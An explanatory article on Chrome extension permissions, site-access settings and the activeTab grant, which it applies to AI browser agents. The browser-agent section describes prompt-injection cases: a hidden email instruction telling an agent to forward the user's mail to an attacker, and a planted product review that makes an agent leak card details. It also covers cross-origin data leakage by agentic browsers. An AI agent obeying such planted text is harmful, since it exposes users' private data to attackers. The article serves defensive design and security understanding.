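# Site access controls and the activeTab permission in browser extensions, and their use as a model for AI agents

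## Extensions, sites and host permissions

A browser extension is a small program that a user adds to a web browser. Extensions block advertisements, fill in passwords, translate pages and, increasingly, put an AI assistant beside the page the user is reading. *Malicious GenAI Chrome Extensions* (Seetharam, Nabeel and Melicher, 2025) reports that the Chrome Web Store, Google's official outlet for extensions, has as many as 180,000 of them, and that a typical user has eight to twelve.

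Most extensions are useful because they can read or change web pages, which also makes them risky. An extension that can fill in a password box can also copy what is in it. Browsers therefore limit which sites an extension can access and, in some cases, for how long. AI agents that click and type in a browser raise a more serious version of the same problem, and some are themselves extensions.

### The parts of an extension

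A Chrome extension is a bundle of ordinary web files. Chrome first reads the manifest, the file in which an extension declares its parts and the permissions it wants. The current format is Manifest V3. An imaginary page clipper, which saves articles for later reading, might have this one:

```json
{
  "manifest_version": 3,
  "name": "Page Clipper",
  "version": "1.0",
  "permissions": ["storage", "scripting"],
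  "host_permissions": ["<all_urls>"],
  "background": { "service_worker": "background.js" },
  "action": { "default_title": "Clip this page" }
}
```

The `background` line names the service worker, the part of the extension that runs outside any web page and responds to events such as a click on the extension's icon. Chrome stops the service worker after a period of inactivity and starts it again at the next event. It is therefore not running for most of the day, but the extension keeps its permissions during that time.

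To read a page, the clipper needs a content script, which is extension code that runs inside a web page. Google's *Content scripts*, a guide for developers, explains that such a script works through the Document Object Model (DOM), the browser's live representation of the page, in which every heading, button and text box is an object that code can read or change. The script and the page's own code share the DOM but have separate variables. A content script can call only a few browser functions directly and sends messages to the service worker for the rest.

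When the user clicks the clipper's icon, the service worker inserts a content script into the open page. The script collects the article's text and sends it back to the service worker, which stores it. The manifest doesn't require a click before these steps run. The developer's code waits for one, but different code under the same manifest could run the same steps on every page as it loads.

### Origins and the same-origin policy

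Ordinary web pages face much stricter limits. Browsers divide the web into origins. *The Web Origin Concept* (Barth, 2011), the internet standard on the subject, defines an origin by its scheme, host and port. The scheme is the `https` at the front of an address, the host is a name such as example.com, and the port is a number that identifies one service on that host and is usually omitted. `http://example.com/` and `http://example.com/path/file` share an origin, while `https://example.com/`, `http://www.example.com/` and `http://example.com:8080/` each have their own. The scheme matters because someone who controls the network can tamper with an unencrypted page, and if the encrypted and unencrypted versions of a site shared an origin, the tampered page could access the encrypted one.

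Under the same-origin policy, scripts from one origin generally cannot read data that belongs to another. *Same-Origin Policy*, a chapter of CS 161's computer security textbook, gives the example of a user who has a malicious site open beside Gmail. The policy stops that site from reading the user's mail or sending mail in the user's name. A page may still send requests to other origins, display their images and run their scripts, but it generally cannot read the responses.

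An extension can work on both sides of this boundary if it has a host permission, which lets it read and change pages and make privileged requests on sites that match a declared pattern. According to Google's *Cross-origin network requests*, code in the service worker can then fetch data from any server that the host permissions cover. A content script cannot, because its requests are treated as coming from the page it runs in, so the same-origin policy applies to them. It can, however, message the service worker, which can make the request instead. Content scripts on the user's mail and bank sites can also send data to the same service worker, so one extension can combine data that the two sites could not read from each other.

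### API permissions, host permissions and match patterns

The clipper's manifest has two separate lines for permissions. The `permissions` line holds API permissions. An API (application programming interface) is a set of functions that the browser offers to programs, and an API permission typically gives an extension access to one such set. For example, `storage` lets an extension keep data, and `bookmarks` lets it read and edit the user's bookmarks. The `host_permissions` line holds permissions for sites. Many functions need both kinds of permission. For instance, an extension can't use the cookie API to read a site's cookies unless it also has a host permission for that site.

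An extension does not always need a host permission to access a site. If a developer lists sites under a different heading, `content_scripts`, Chrome inserts the extension's script into those sites without a separate host permission. *Extension Permissions*, a design document from Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome, explains that Chrome treats the two kinds of listing alike in its warnings to users, since either one lets the extension read and change a site's data. Google also lists the debugger API, a powerful interface for controlling pages, as an exception that needs no host permission.

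A host permission identifies its sites with a match pattern, which has the form scheme, host, path. An asterisk stands for "any". Three patterns show the range:

| Pattern | Read aloud | Covers | Does not cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| `https://mail.google.com/*` | Every page on mail.google.com, over HTTPS | The user's Gmail inbox | `https://docs.google.com/` |
| `https://*.google.com/*` | Every page on google.com and on any host under it, over HTTPS | Gmail, Docs, Maps | `https://google.es/` |
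| `<all_urls>` | Every address with a permitted scheme | Any website | Chrome's own settings pages |

Only the first of these patterns corresponds to a single origin. The second covers every subdomain that Google runs now or adds later. A host permission must include a path, but Google says that Chrome ignores it. A developer who writes `https://www.google.com/maps/*` as a host permission therefore gets all of www.google.com, and no host permission can be limited to a single document or folder on a site.

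Chrome turns these lines into warnings when a user installs the extension. Google's *Declare permissions and warn users* lists the warning for `<all_urls>` as "Read and change all your data on the websites you visit". The warning for a single site omits "all" and replaces "the websites you visit" with the site's name.

### What access to a logged-in site allows

That warning is true, though "your data" is easy to overlook. *EmPoWeb* (2019) points out that an extension with `<all_urls>` can read and write the user's private data on any mail, banking or social site where the user is logged in. The extension works inside the page after the browser has decrypted it and the user has signed in, so it does not have to break the connection's encryption or guess a password.

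On a mail page, a content script can read every message on the screen, open others, and write and send new ones. Since many services send password-reset links by email, access to the inbox often gives access to other accounts too. On a bank page, a content script can read balances and account numbers and change what the customer sees. *DOMtegrity* (2019) demonstrates this with two proof-of-concept attacks that alter the DOM on the real websites of HSBC and Barclays. A content script can also hide the bank's password box and put its own text box in the same place, so that the user unknowingly types the password into the script's box.

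*Passwords and FIDO2 Are Meant To Be Secret* (2025) describes a second way for extensions to get the password: they use the API for observing network traffic to read it from the outgoing web request before the browser transmits it. Google's help page for users puts access to all sites in its highest risk category, with a bank account as the example. It adds that an extension with this warning can be dangerous but isn't necessarily.

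### Least privilege

The clipper's user saves perhaps two articles a day, but the clipper has permission to read every page the user opens, including their inbox and bank account pages. This breaks the principle of least privilege, the rule in computer security that a program should have only the access its job requires.

Many extensions have long had more privileges than they need. In 2010 Firefox extensions ran with the user's full privileges, so they could read and write any file and start other programs. In *Protecting Browsers from Extension Vulnerabilities*, Barth, Saxena and Boodman (2010) examined 25 popular Firefox extensions and found that 88% needed less than that. They were concerned about well-meaning developers who are not security experts and write code that a malicious website can exploit.

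Google's *Permission warning guidelines* tell developers to request only the permissions that support an extension's main function. This advice does not go quite far enough for the clipper. Its user may want to save any page, so a list of sites drawn up in advance will not work, and `<all_urls>` arguably describes the sites it needs accurately. However, the clipper needs access to only one site for a second or two each time the user saves a page, while `<all_urls>` gives it access to every site indefinitely.

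Standing access persists across tasks until someone revokes it, while task-scoped access is limited to the sites and time that one task needs. In Chrome, the user can move the clipper from standing access towards task-scoped access by restricting it in the browser's site settings, or the developer can do so by replacing `<all_urls>` with `activeTab`. The `activeTab` permission gives temporary access to the current tab's site when the user invokes the extension.

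### How unused access turns into harm

Permission that nobody uses hurts nobody. The trouble is that the user has no say in who will use it later, or how.

Some developers are malicious from the start. Seetharam and colleagues collected 5,551 AI-themed extensions that appeared in the Chrome Web Store between January and mid-September 2025 and identified 154 malicious ones that nobody had reported, just under 3%. The share across the whole store may well differ, because AI themes attract impostors. They analysed 341 malicious extensions in total, including cases that were already public. Of these, 29 exploited interest in generative AI, with names such as "Perplexity search" and "DeepSeek AI Chat". Some sent users' data to the attacker, and others redirected users' searches. A permission warning is a weak defence here, because a supposed AI assistant has a believable reason to request access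 to every site.

Other extensions are legitimate when users install them but become malicious after a change of ownership. QuickLens, a tool for searching the screen with Google Lens, carried a "Featured" badge from Google. SC Media reports that on February 17, 2026, after the extension changed owners, about 7,000 users received a malicious version that stripped protective headers from web pages and tried to steal cryptocurrency. Annex Security, a firm that investigates extensions, told The Hacker News (2026) that in this pattern "the new owner pushes a weaponized update to every existing user". Attackers have also taken over extensions without buying them, by phishing developers for their store accounts and publishing updates in their name.

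Chrome has a safeguard against such updates. If a new version adds a permission that requires a new warning, Chrome disables the extension until the user agrees. But an extension that already holds `<all_urls>` doesn't need permission for any more websites, so a new owner could rewrite the clipper to copy every page its users visit without triggering a permission prompt. The remaining safeguard is Google's code review, which Manifest V3 makes easier by requiring all of the extension's code to be in the package.

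A hostile page can also make an extension do harm when its developer is honest and still controls it. Google's guide to cross-origin requests gives the example of an extension that shows an item's price at another shop. Its content script sends a web address to the service worker, which fetches the contents and returns them. A malicious page may be able to forge that message with a different address, such as one at the user's mail provider, and the service worker cannot distinguish the forgery from a real request. The guide recommends that the content script send only the item's number and the service worker build the address itself.

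However an attacker compromises an extension, they get the access it already had. That includes every site the user is logged in to if the extension has `<all_urls>`, but only one shop's site if its access was limited to that shop.

### Browser agents and prompt injection

A browser agent is an AI system that reads pages and clicks, types and navigates in a browser for a user. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* describes a Chrome extension that lets the company's model, Claude, view the open page, type text, follow links, move between pages and fill out forms, with the user's existing logins. Other agents, such as Perplexity Comet and ChatGPT Atlas, come as whole browsers. All of them are exposed to prompt injection, which is text in a page or document that a model takes as instructions, against the user's wishes. In Anthropic's example, a user asks Claude to draft replies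 to some emails, and one message contains a hidden instruction to forward the other emails to an attacker.

The price-comparison extension has a similar weakness, which security engineers call the confused deputy problem. Someone with few privileges tricks a program with many into using them for that person. A developer can fix the extension with a few lines of code, but David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that there may be no such fix for language models. The article calls them "inherently confusable" because a model does not internally separate data from instructions and only predicts the next piece of text. Designers should therefore limit what a misled model can do.

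Anthropic's recent results are better than one might expect from that argument. In its current tests with full safeguards on, no attacks succeeded against Claude Opus 5, and 0.3% succeeded against Claude Fable 5. By comparison, 16.7% succeeded against the older Opus 4.5 with the best safeguards of November 2025. Anthropic still calls prompt injection a moving target, and a low success rate does not measure how much harm a rare successful attack would do.

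Harm can also occur without an attacker. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers*, point out that an agent keeps a history of what it has read, so it still has information from one site when it types into the next. If a user asks an agent to summarize a page that embeds another site's content and to type the summary into a box on that page, the agent may copy the embedded content into the box. The browser's same-origin policy does not catch this, because no script has read anything it should not. All five agentic browsers they tested leaked data between origins at rates well above zero.

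An AI agent can be given standing access to the sites its user visits, or access only to the sites needed for one task. Standing access suits open-ended tasks, where neither the user nor the agent knows at the outset which sites the work will involve. Task-scoped access keeps an agent that is hijacked while shopping from reaching the user's bank. It helps less against attacks within the shop, because the agent needs access to the shop and the malicious content can be part of it. *Prismata* (2026) gives a hypothetical example in which Alice asks her agent to order the best-reviewed bow tie, and Eve has planted a review on the product page whose text makes the agent leak Alice's card details through the shop's own features.

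## How Chrome decides whether an extension may touch a page

Chrome decides whether an extension can access a page each time the extension tries. The page clipper's user agreed to `<all_urls>` when they installed it, but Chrome can still keep the clipper out of a particular page, perhaps because an employer has blocked the site or the user has since restricted the clipper. One function in the Chromium source file *permissions_data.cc* combines these conditions and returns one of three results for a page: allowed, denied or withheld.

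Withheld access is access to a site that the extension declared but that the user's settings currently block. In Chromium's *extension action runner* (2014), the source file that handles an extension's attempts to run scripts, Chrome drops the script if access is "denied", but if access is "withheld", it queues the script and updates the extension's icon to show that the extension is waiting to run. The user can then grant the extension access with a click.

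### The order of the checks

In Chrome 139, the function makes these checks in order and stops at the first one that applies:

1. Denied, if a company's or school's policy blocks the site for this extension.
2. Denied, if the page is one that extensions may never touch.
3. Denied, if the user has blocked all extensions on the site. This check runs only with Chrome's experimental new extensions menu.
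4. Allowed, if the extension has a temporary grant that covers this page in this tab.
5. Allowed, if the extension's current permissions cover the page.
6. Withheld, if its withheld permissions cover the page.
7. Denied in every other case, usually because the extension never declared the site.

Chrome checks blocks before grants, so clicking an extension's icon can't give it access to a site that an administrator has blocked. It checks temporary grants before withheld permissions, and on-click access depends on this order because it lets a click temporarily override the user's own restriction.

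A policy, in the first check, is a setting an organisation uses to manage Chrome on its computers. An administrator can block hosts for all extensions or write separate rules for a single one, and can list exceptions that override the block. In *PSA*, a notice from Google's Chrome team to extension developers and the discussion that followed, Oliver Dunk (2024) points out that people can still install an extension under such a policy, but it loses access to the blocked sites. Chromium's programmers acknowledge in a comment that the block has a small gap, because an extension could embed a blocked site in another page and take a screenshot of that page. A site can prevent this by refusing to let other pages embed it.

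Extensions may never touch certain pages, including Chrome's own pages (such as `chrome://settings`), the Chrome Web Store and the pages of other extensions. Otherwise, an extension could press buttons on the settings page to lift the user's restrictions on it. Extensions built into Chrome and those on a special allowlist are exempt. After a click gives it a temporary grant, an extension can take a screenshot of these pages, but it still can't run code in them.

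For declared content scripts, Chrome checks the sites listed under `content_scripts`. For code that the service worker inserts, it checks the host permissions. If a site is listed only under `content_scripts`, the declared script can run there but other code from the extension cannot.

### The permissions behind the checks

The later checks depend on what Chrome has recorded about the extension. Chromium's design document describes three sets of permissions that Chrome saves to disk and two that it keeps only in memory:

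| Set | Contents | Saved to disk |
|---|---|---|
| Granted | Every permission the user has ever agreed to and has not revoked | Yes |
| Active | The permissions the extension has in use, before Chrome subtracts withheld sites | Yes |
| Runtime-granted | Sites the user has allowed since installation, through Chrome's controls or by accepting a request | Yes |
| Withheld | Sites the manifest requires but the user's settings deny | No |
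| Tab-specific | Sites covered by a temporary grant, listed by tab | No |

The granted set contains all the permissions an extension can have without asking the user again, and it can be larger than the active set. Suppose version 1 of an extension requires `bookmarks` and version 2 drops it. When a user who installed version 1 updates to version 2, `bookmarks` leaves the active set but stays in the granted set.

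To work out an extension's current permissions, Chrome compares the active set with the manifest. The manifest has required permissions, which the extension requests at installation, and optional ones, which it may ask for later. In the notation of sets, where ∪ combines two sets and ∩ keeps only what they share:

```
current = active ∩ (required ∪ optional)
```

An extension therefore can't use a permission that its present manifest doesn't mention, even if an old record of it survives. If the user has restricted the extension's sites, Chrome narrows the result further:

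```
current  = active ∩ (required ∪ optional) ∩ runtime-granted
withheld = required − current
```

This second step affects only site access. Chromium's *permissions manager* (2021), the source file that does the calculation, always leaves API permissions in place. An extension with the `bookmarks` permission can still read all of the user's bookmarks, even if the user has limited it to on-click access.

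The intersection also determines access when the user and the developer name different sites. If an extension declares `*://mail.google.com/*`, which covers Gmail with or without encryption, and the user allows `https://*.google.com/*`, the extension gets only what is in both, `https://mail.google.com/*`. Chromium deliberately lets users allow more than an extension has requested. Users then don't have to work out the exact pattern, and if the extension later requests another pattern within the same host, Chrome can add it without asking. Until then, Chrome stores the extra permission, but it gives the running extension no additional access.

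Chrome never withholds sites from extensions that an administrator has installed by policy. An employee can't put the company's monitoring extension on click.

Chrome keeps a temporary grant in memory under the tab's number and erases it when the grant ends. It doesn't save the grant in any of the three stored sets, because the effect of a single click would then outlast the grant. Chrome uses the active set to restore an extension's permissions when it loads, so a temporary grant saved there would come back after a restart, when the tab might no longer exist. If the grant were saved in the granted set, one click on the clipper at a bank's site would count as lasting consent to access that site, and a later update to the clipper could require that access without a new warning. If it were saved in the runtime-granted set, the clipper would run automatically on the bank's site from then on.

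### The three site-access settings

Users control withholding by choosing one of three settings. Google introduced these settings in Chrome 70 and described them in *User controls for host permissions*, a guide on the Chrome for Developers site. They appear on the `chrome://extensions` page and in the context menu of the extension's icon.

Under "on click", the extension can access a page only after the user invokes it there, and access ends when the tab closes or moves to another origin. Under "on specific sites", the extension runs automatically on the sites the user has chosen and needs a click on any other site it declared. Under "on all sites", it runs automatically on every site declared in its manifest, but only on those, so the name is a little misleading.

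An imaginary price checker declares two shops, `shop-a.example` and `shop-b.example`, and inserts a content script into every page on both. It doesn't declare `bank.example` or have the `activeTab` permission.

| Setting | Shop A | Shop B | Bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| On click | Waits for a click | Waits for a click | No access, even after a click |
| On specific sites, with only Shop A chosen | Runs as the page loads | Waits for a click | No access, even after a click |
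| On all sites | Runs as the page loads | Runs as the page loads | No access, even after a click |

For the clipper, the bank's column would look like Shop B's, because `<all_urls>` also covers the bank. The settings therefore matter much more for an extension with broad permissions than for one whose developer listed a couple of shops.

In Chrome's records, "on all sites" turns withholding off for the extension. The other two settings turn it on and differ in which sites are in the runtime-granted set. When a user on a page at Shop A changes the extension to "on click", Chromium's *site permissions helper* (2022) removes any blanket grant and the grant for Shop A. It keeps the grants for other sites the user allowed one by one, so the extension still runs automatically on those, which users could easily miss.

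When Chrome withholds an extension's access to a site, it holds back the extension's content scripts, and any scripts and style sheets its background code inserts, until the user allows them. An extension that intercepts a page's network requests can't see or change requests from that site. In all these cases Chrome marks the extension's icon to show the user that the extension has tried to get access.

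If an extension tries to read a withheld site's cookies, or to fetch data from that site in the background, it gets the same error as if its manifest didn't list the site. According to Chrome for Developers, Chrome doesn't mark the extension's icon in these cases because no tab is associated with the attempt. Suppose the price checker's user has allowed only Shop A. The content script runs there as usual and asks the service worker for Shop B's price, but the service worker's request to Shop B fails. The user sees no prices and no indication that their own setting is the cause.

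Some developers respond by pressuring users. In the discussion under Dunk's notice, Roberto Oneto described adding a check that detects when a user has removed access to a site the extension requires and warns them that the extension is now useless. Dunk replied that the Chrome team generally sees the extra choice as positive.

Users can't set an extension to run everywhere except one site, such as their bank. Tassinari (2025), in *"extensions-menu-access-control" allow to disable one extension on one website*, asked Google for a way to turn off one extension on one site, because the writing assistant Grammarly was interfering with pages under development. Dunk answered that the team had considered this and had no plans to add it, because it would give extensions too many possible states and many users already struggle to understand when extensions can run. An administrator can write this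 rule in a policy, but an ordinary user has to set the extension to run only when clicked or list every site where it may run.

### What a click runs, and when the page must reload

Suppose the user sets the price checker to run on click and opens a page at Shop A. When the content script is due to run, the check returns "withheld" and Chrome queues the script. When the user clicks the icon, Chrome creates a temporary grant for that tab. `activeTab` provides the same kind of grant, but Chromium's *active tab permission granter* gives it for any withheld site, even if the manifest doesn't include `activeTab`. Chrome then either runs the queued script immediately or offers to reload the page.

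A reload is necessary if the extension was blocked from intercepting network requests that the page has already made, or if Chrome blocked a content script set to run at `document_start`, before the browser builds the page. Such a script might need to change a function before the page's own code uses it, so running it later would be pointless. In both cases, Chrome gives the extension access immediately but doesn't run the blocked actions until the user reloads the page.

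Other content scripts run at `document_end`, when the DOM is complete, or at `document_idle`, shortly after that. According to Google's guide from the time of Chrome 70, `document_end` scripts also need a page reload, but later Chromium code runs both kinds as soon as the user clicks.

If anything is waiting, the click deals only with that and doesn't open the extension's popup or trigger its usual action, so the user may have to click again. The clipper has no script waiting, so one click saves the article without a reload.

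Icons that open a side panel are an exception. If the extension has nothing waiting to run, clicking one opens the panel but doesn't give the extension temporary access. Chromium's programmers reasoned that a panel can stay open while the user moves between tabs, and access to one tab shouldn't carry over to the next.

Chrome also offers to reload the page when the user takes away an extension's access. Switching an extension to "on click" while on a page ends any temporary grant it has in that tab, but a script that has already run may have changed the page. Chromium's programmers note that determining whether an extension has affected a page is complicated, so Chrome offers the reload every time. Reloading removes those changes but can't recover data that the extension has already copied.

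### How an extension asks for another site

An extension can request access to sites after installation if its developer lists them under `optional_host_permissions`. It gets access to these sites only if the user agrees. The reference page for the permissions API on Chrome for Developers recommends the pattern `https://*/*` for extensions whose sites can't be known in advance. The extension can then request access to any HTTPS site individually.

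A version of the clipper with this pattern could have a button that runs the following code:

```js
clipButton.addEventListener("click", async () => {
  const granted = await chrome.permissions.request({
    origins: ["https://news.example/*"]
  });
  if (granted) clipPage();
});
```

`permissions.request` works only during a user gesture, a deliberate act such as a click that the browser itself registers, so code that runs on a timer in the service worker can't bring up a prompt. One participant in *Feature Request*, a discussion among extension developers, suspects that restrictions like this exist to prevent spam. A user can close a website that pesters them, but an extension is part of the browser, so it could keep asking until the user gave in.

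The extension can request access only to sites that match its optional patterns or to required sites where the user has withheld access. As with any host permission, the request covers the whole of `news.example` rather than one article. Chrome shows a prompt if the new permission would produce a warning that the user hasn't already accepted.

If the user agrees, the permission does not expire. Chrome adds it to the active and granted sets, which survive a restart. If a user clipped articles from twenty newspapers, this version of the clipper would keep access to all twenty sites long after the user had saved the articles. That is still much better than access to every site, and it excludes the user's inbox and bank unless the user clips a page there.

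Optional permissions also benefit developers, because adding them in an update never causes Chrome to disable the extension, whereas adding required ones can.

### Why removing a permission does not revoke it

A careful developer could try to make the clipper's access temporary by calling `permissions.remove` to give up access to each site after use. Chrome's reference page recommends removing permissions that an extension no longer needs. But according to the same page, if the extension requests the permission again, Chrome usually restores it without prompting the user.

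`permissions.remove` deletes the site from the active set of permissions but leaves it in the granted set. The extension loses access, but Chrome still has a record that the user once agreed, so it doesn't prompt the user again when the extension calls `permissions.request` for the same site.

Removal does give some protection against a malicious page that exploits a bug in the clipper, because the attacker gets only the access that the clipper has at that moment, and getting a removed site back takes another user gesture. It protects much less against the developer, or whoever controls the extension later, because any click on a button inside the extension counts as a gesture, even if the user doesn't know what the button does. `permissions.remove` also has no effect on required permissions, so the original clipper couldn't use it to give up `<all_urls>`.

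When an extension updates, Chrome decides whether the user must approve the update by comparing the warnings for its permissions with those for the granted set, not the active set. In Chromium's example, an extension has a permission in version 1, drops it in version 2 and restores it in version 3. Chrome leaves version 3 enabled for people who installed version 1 but disables it for people who started with version 2, because they never agreed to that permission.

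Suppose the clipper's developer replaces `<all_urls>` with `activeTab`, following the principle of least privilege. This makes new users safer, and existing users too as long as the manifest stays that way. But existing users still have `<all_urls>` in their granted set. If the developer sold the clipper, as happened with QuickLens, the buyer could restore `<all_urls>` in an update and those users would see no prompt.

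Google has made this record visible without changing how it works. Since Chrome 130, the `chrome://extensions` page has shown the granted set rather than only the active permissions, so users can see what an extension could regain. Dunk called this a stopgap. Jackie Han, a developer, objected that it might confuse people, because long-standing users of an extension that switched from all sites to `activeTab` would still see the old, alarming warning. The warning is still accurate because the extension could return to all sites without asking them.

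In January 2025, Shashi Kiran, another developer in the same discussion, reported a problem with an extension that had required access to all encrypted sites. A new version asked for access to each site separately. Chrome showed the prompts, but the extension could access a site even if the user refused. Dunk thought the prompt, rather than the access, was unexpected because the user had already granted the permission, and left the Chrome team to look into it as a possible bug.

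According to developers in the discussion, Firefox always asks the user again after an extension has removed a permission. In January 2025 Dunk said the Chrome team was discussing a similar change, which would make `permissions.remove` clear both sets. The list of extension changes on Google's Chrome for Developers site, which had reached Chrome 153 by September 2026, doesn't include it.

Users have more reliable options than the extension does. If they restrict which sites the extension can access, Chrome withholds access to any site they haven't allowed, even if it is in the granted set. Uninstalling the extension apparently clears the record. One developer complained that uninstalling and reinstalling was the only way to see the permission prompts again during testing.

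### The new extensions menu

Few of these controls are easy to find. In November 2024, Google announced a redesign of the menu behind the puzzle-piece button in Chrome's toolbar (*Prepare your extension as we begin testing a new extensions menu*, Chrome for Developers, 2024). The new menu shows more clearly which extensions can run on the open page and lets the user change their access there. It also lets the user block all extensions on a site, which is the third check in the list above. The redesign doesn't change the access extensions get at installation.

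Google doesn't appear to have released the menu generally by late 2026. It planned to start with a small share of users of Canary, an early test version of Chrome. In February 2025, Dunk told developers that the experiments were at a very early stage and had not reached the stable version that most people use. That July, Dunk said the number of users with the menu hadn't changed significantly. Chrome for Developers' *What's happening in Chrome Extensions, June 2025* (2025) called the menu experimental. Neither the list of changes up to Chrome 153 nor *What's new in web extensions* (Mihajlija, 2026), which sums up the extension announcements at Google's 2026 developer conference, announces its release. A small trial on the stable version could have begun without an announcement. Users can turn the menu on now with the "Extensions Menu Access Control" flag at `chrome://flags`.

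Developers who tried the new menu were mostly unhappy. *The new extensions menu is unwieldy due to overabundance of extraneous info* (woxxom, 2025) complained that descriptions of site access filled half the text and made it hard to find an extension by name. Cuyler Stuwe, a long-time extension developer, couldn't tell whether the switch beside each extension turned it off everywhere or only on the open site. Dunk answered that the emphasis on site access was intentional, because many users give extensions broad access without understanding what it allows. He added that user studies had guided the design.

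Alexei Miagkov's more basic objection was that Google should make the Chrome Web Store safe instead of expecting users to protect themselves with "partial trust" controls. Miagkov argued that users assume Google has vetted the extensions in its store, and that they will dismiss unwanted settings as fast as they can, sometimes agreeing to things by mistake. This is a fair criticism of relying on the settings alone, but it is less convincing as a reason not to have them, because a legitimate extension can change hands after Google has reviewed it, and limits on its access still apply to the new owner.

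From Chrome 133, an extension can also request access to a tab where the user has withheld it, by calling `permissions.addHostAccessRequest`. An "Allow" message then appears beside the puzzle-piece button. Unlike `permissions.request`, this call doesn't need a user gesture. In Google's sample code, an extension makes the request when the tab reaches a shop's checkout page. The message interrupts the user less than a prompt does, and they can ignore it.

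Chrome limits these requests in several ways:

- Each request belongs to one tab, and Chrome clears it when the tab moves to another origin. Chromium's *host access request helper* (2024) also forgets at that point that the user dismissed a request, so the extension can ask again on a later visit.
- Chrome may throttle an extension that asks too often, and users can turn off its requests entirely.
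- In Chromium's code, Chrome ignores a request for a page that extensions may never touch, a site that a policy blocks, or a site that the manifest lists neither as required nor as optional.
- Calls do nothing for users who don't have the new menu, which for now means most users.

The "Allow" buttons in the menu and the toolbar most likely both now give standing access to the site, although Google's announcement is unclear about the toolbar button. According to the announcement, "Allow" in the menu gives persistent access to the host, which the user can later withhold. The announcement describes the toolbar button only as a faster way to give "immediate access", which could mean access to the current page alone. The function's definition in a January 2026 copy of Chromium's source code does not make this distinction, and states that an accepted request "grants persistent access to the site's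 top origin". The same code can also change the stored site access of several extensions at once, which would suit a toolbar button that answers several requests together. An older version had a similar function for temporary grants, so the toolbar button may once have given only temporary access.

For a user who wants to give an extension access to a site just once, clicking the extension's icon is therefore better than clicking "Allow". Clicking the icon grants the extension temporary access to the tab, and Chrome then removes the pending request.

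## The activeTab grant from click to expiry

On-click access lets a user restrict an extension that asked for a lot. With `activeTab`, the developer asks for less in the first place, so every user gets the restricted version without changing a setting. The page clipper's manifest needs only a small edit:

```json
{
  "manifest_version": 3,
  "name": "Page Clipper",
  "version": "2.0",
  "permissions": ["activeTab", "scripting", "storage"],
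  "background": { "service_worker": "background.js" },
  "action": { "default_title": "Clip this page" }
}
```

The `host_permissions` line is gone, and `activeTab` is now listed among the API permissions. The clipper still needs `scripting`, which provides the function that inserts a script, while `activeTab` determines where the clipper may use that function.

Chrome shows no warning about websites when someone installs this version, because the clipper can't access any site yet. Chrome's guide to `activeTab` recommends it as a replacement for many uses of `<all_urls>`, and gives a web clipper as an example of an extension that doesn't need lasting access to every site.

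### The four gestures

Chrome creates a grant when the user does one of four things:

- clicks the extension's icon in the toolbar
- chooses an item that the extension added to the right-click menu
- presses a keyboard shortcut that the extension registered
- accepts a suggestion that the extension offered in the address bar

The list of user actions that grant `activeTab` is nearly as old as the permission. Chromium's *Hook the activeTab permission up to the omnibox, page action* (2012), a code change made that June, connected `activeTab` to the address bar and the right-click menu, and left keyboard shortcuts for later. Firefox has a similar list, but it has counted address-bar suggestions as user actions only since version 142, according to MDN's *User actions*, a reference page for extension developers.

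When a user right-clicked a background tab and picked an extension's menu item, Firefox used to give the extension access to the active tab instead of the one clicked. In Mozilla's *activeTab permission not granted for tab on which the contextmenu is used*, one reviewer was "on the fence" about changing this because the documentation promised access to the active tab only, but the change went into Firefox 63. A user who right-clicks a tab expects something to happen to that tab, and without the change developers would have requested `<all_urls>` to act on it.

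### What Chrome records

Suppose the user opens `https://news.example/story` and clicks the clipper's icon. In Chromium's code, the browser then takes these steps:

1. It checks whether the clipper already has a grant in this tab. If so, it creates no new one.
2. It looks up the address of the page that has actually loaded. A page that is still on its way doesn't count.
3. It checks that the manifest includes `activeTab` or that the user has withheld this site from the extension.
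4. It records the page's origin under the tab's number, along with permission to see the tab's address, title and icon.
5. It allows the clipper's own background code to make privileged requests to that origin.
6. It passes the new permission to the page, and only then runs any scripts that were waiting for it.

The record leaves out the path. The user clicked on one story, but the clipper now has access to everything under `https://news.example/`.

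While the grant lasts, the clipper can insert scripts and style sheets into the page and take screenshots of it. It can also read the tab's address, which Chrome hid from it before the click. An extension that also has the `webRequest` permission can intercept the tab's network requests, but only those to the page's own origin.

A click lets an extension read a local file open in the tab only if the user has turned on "Allow access to file URLs" for that extension. The click alone used to be enough, until Chromium's *Extensions* (2018), a code change from April of that year, made Chrome respect the setting.

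### How long the grant lasts

In Chrome's example, the user invokes an extension on `https://example.com`. The extension keeps its access if the user then navigates to `https://example.com/foo`, but loses it if they navigate to `https://chromium.org`. The table extends the example to other cases, using Chromium's code and tests.

| What happens after the click on `https://example.com` | The extension's access |
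|---|---|
| The user reloads the page | Continues |
| The user jumps to a heading on the same page | Continues |
| The user goes to `https://example.com/foo` | Continues |
| An advert embedded in the page loads a new advert | Continues |
| The user opens `https://example.com` in a second tab | Continues in the first tab, none in the second |
| The user goes to `https://www.example.com` | Ends |
| The user goes to `https://chromium.org` | Ends |
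| The user returns from `https://chromium.org` | None until the next click |
| The user closes the tab or disables the extension | Ends |

In one test from a Chromium test file (2012), an extension has a grant for `www.google.com`, and Chrome must still block it from `mail.google.com`. A match pattern such as `https://*.google.com/*` would cover both hosts, so a grant is narrower than many ordinary host permissions. It can also end partway through a task, for instance when a shop moves its customer from `www.shop.example` to `checkout.shop.example`.

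The effect of a redirect is harder to predict. Suppose a link on example.com leads to a separate login service, which sends the user back to `https://example.com/account`. Chromium's *Navigation Concepts* describes two ways for the service to do this, which would look much the same to the user. In a server redirect, the service replies with a new address and the browser never loads a page from it. In a client redirect, a page from the service loads first and then sends the browser onwards. According to a definition in Chromium (2015), Chrome tests for a change of origin by comparing the previous page in the tab with the new one. The grant should therefore survive a server redirect, because both pages belong to example.com, and end with a client redirect, because the login page was briefly in the tab.

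Grants have no time limit. If a tab stays on example.com for two weeks and the browser doesn't restart, the extension can read it for two weeks.

### The change in Chrome 72

According to an older edition of Chrome's guide, the present rule dates from Chrome 72, two versions after the site-access settings arrived. Before version 72, Chrome cleared the grant each time a new page loaded in the tab, even one from the same site, so the move to `/foo` would have ended it.

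Chromium's programmers had been testing the longer grant since 2014 in an experimental feature that held back extensions' scripts until the user acted. The feature was almost unusable if every new page on a site needed another click. Chromium's records of the change show that the programmers limited the longer grant to that experiment because they hadn't confirmed that it was safe. In a code comment from the time, a programmer doubted that it would suit `activeTab` in general, at least without a new interface. The longer grant later spread to the site-access settings and then, in Chrome 72, to every extension with `activeTab`.

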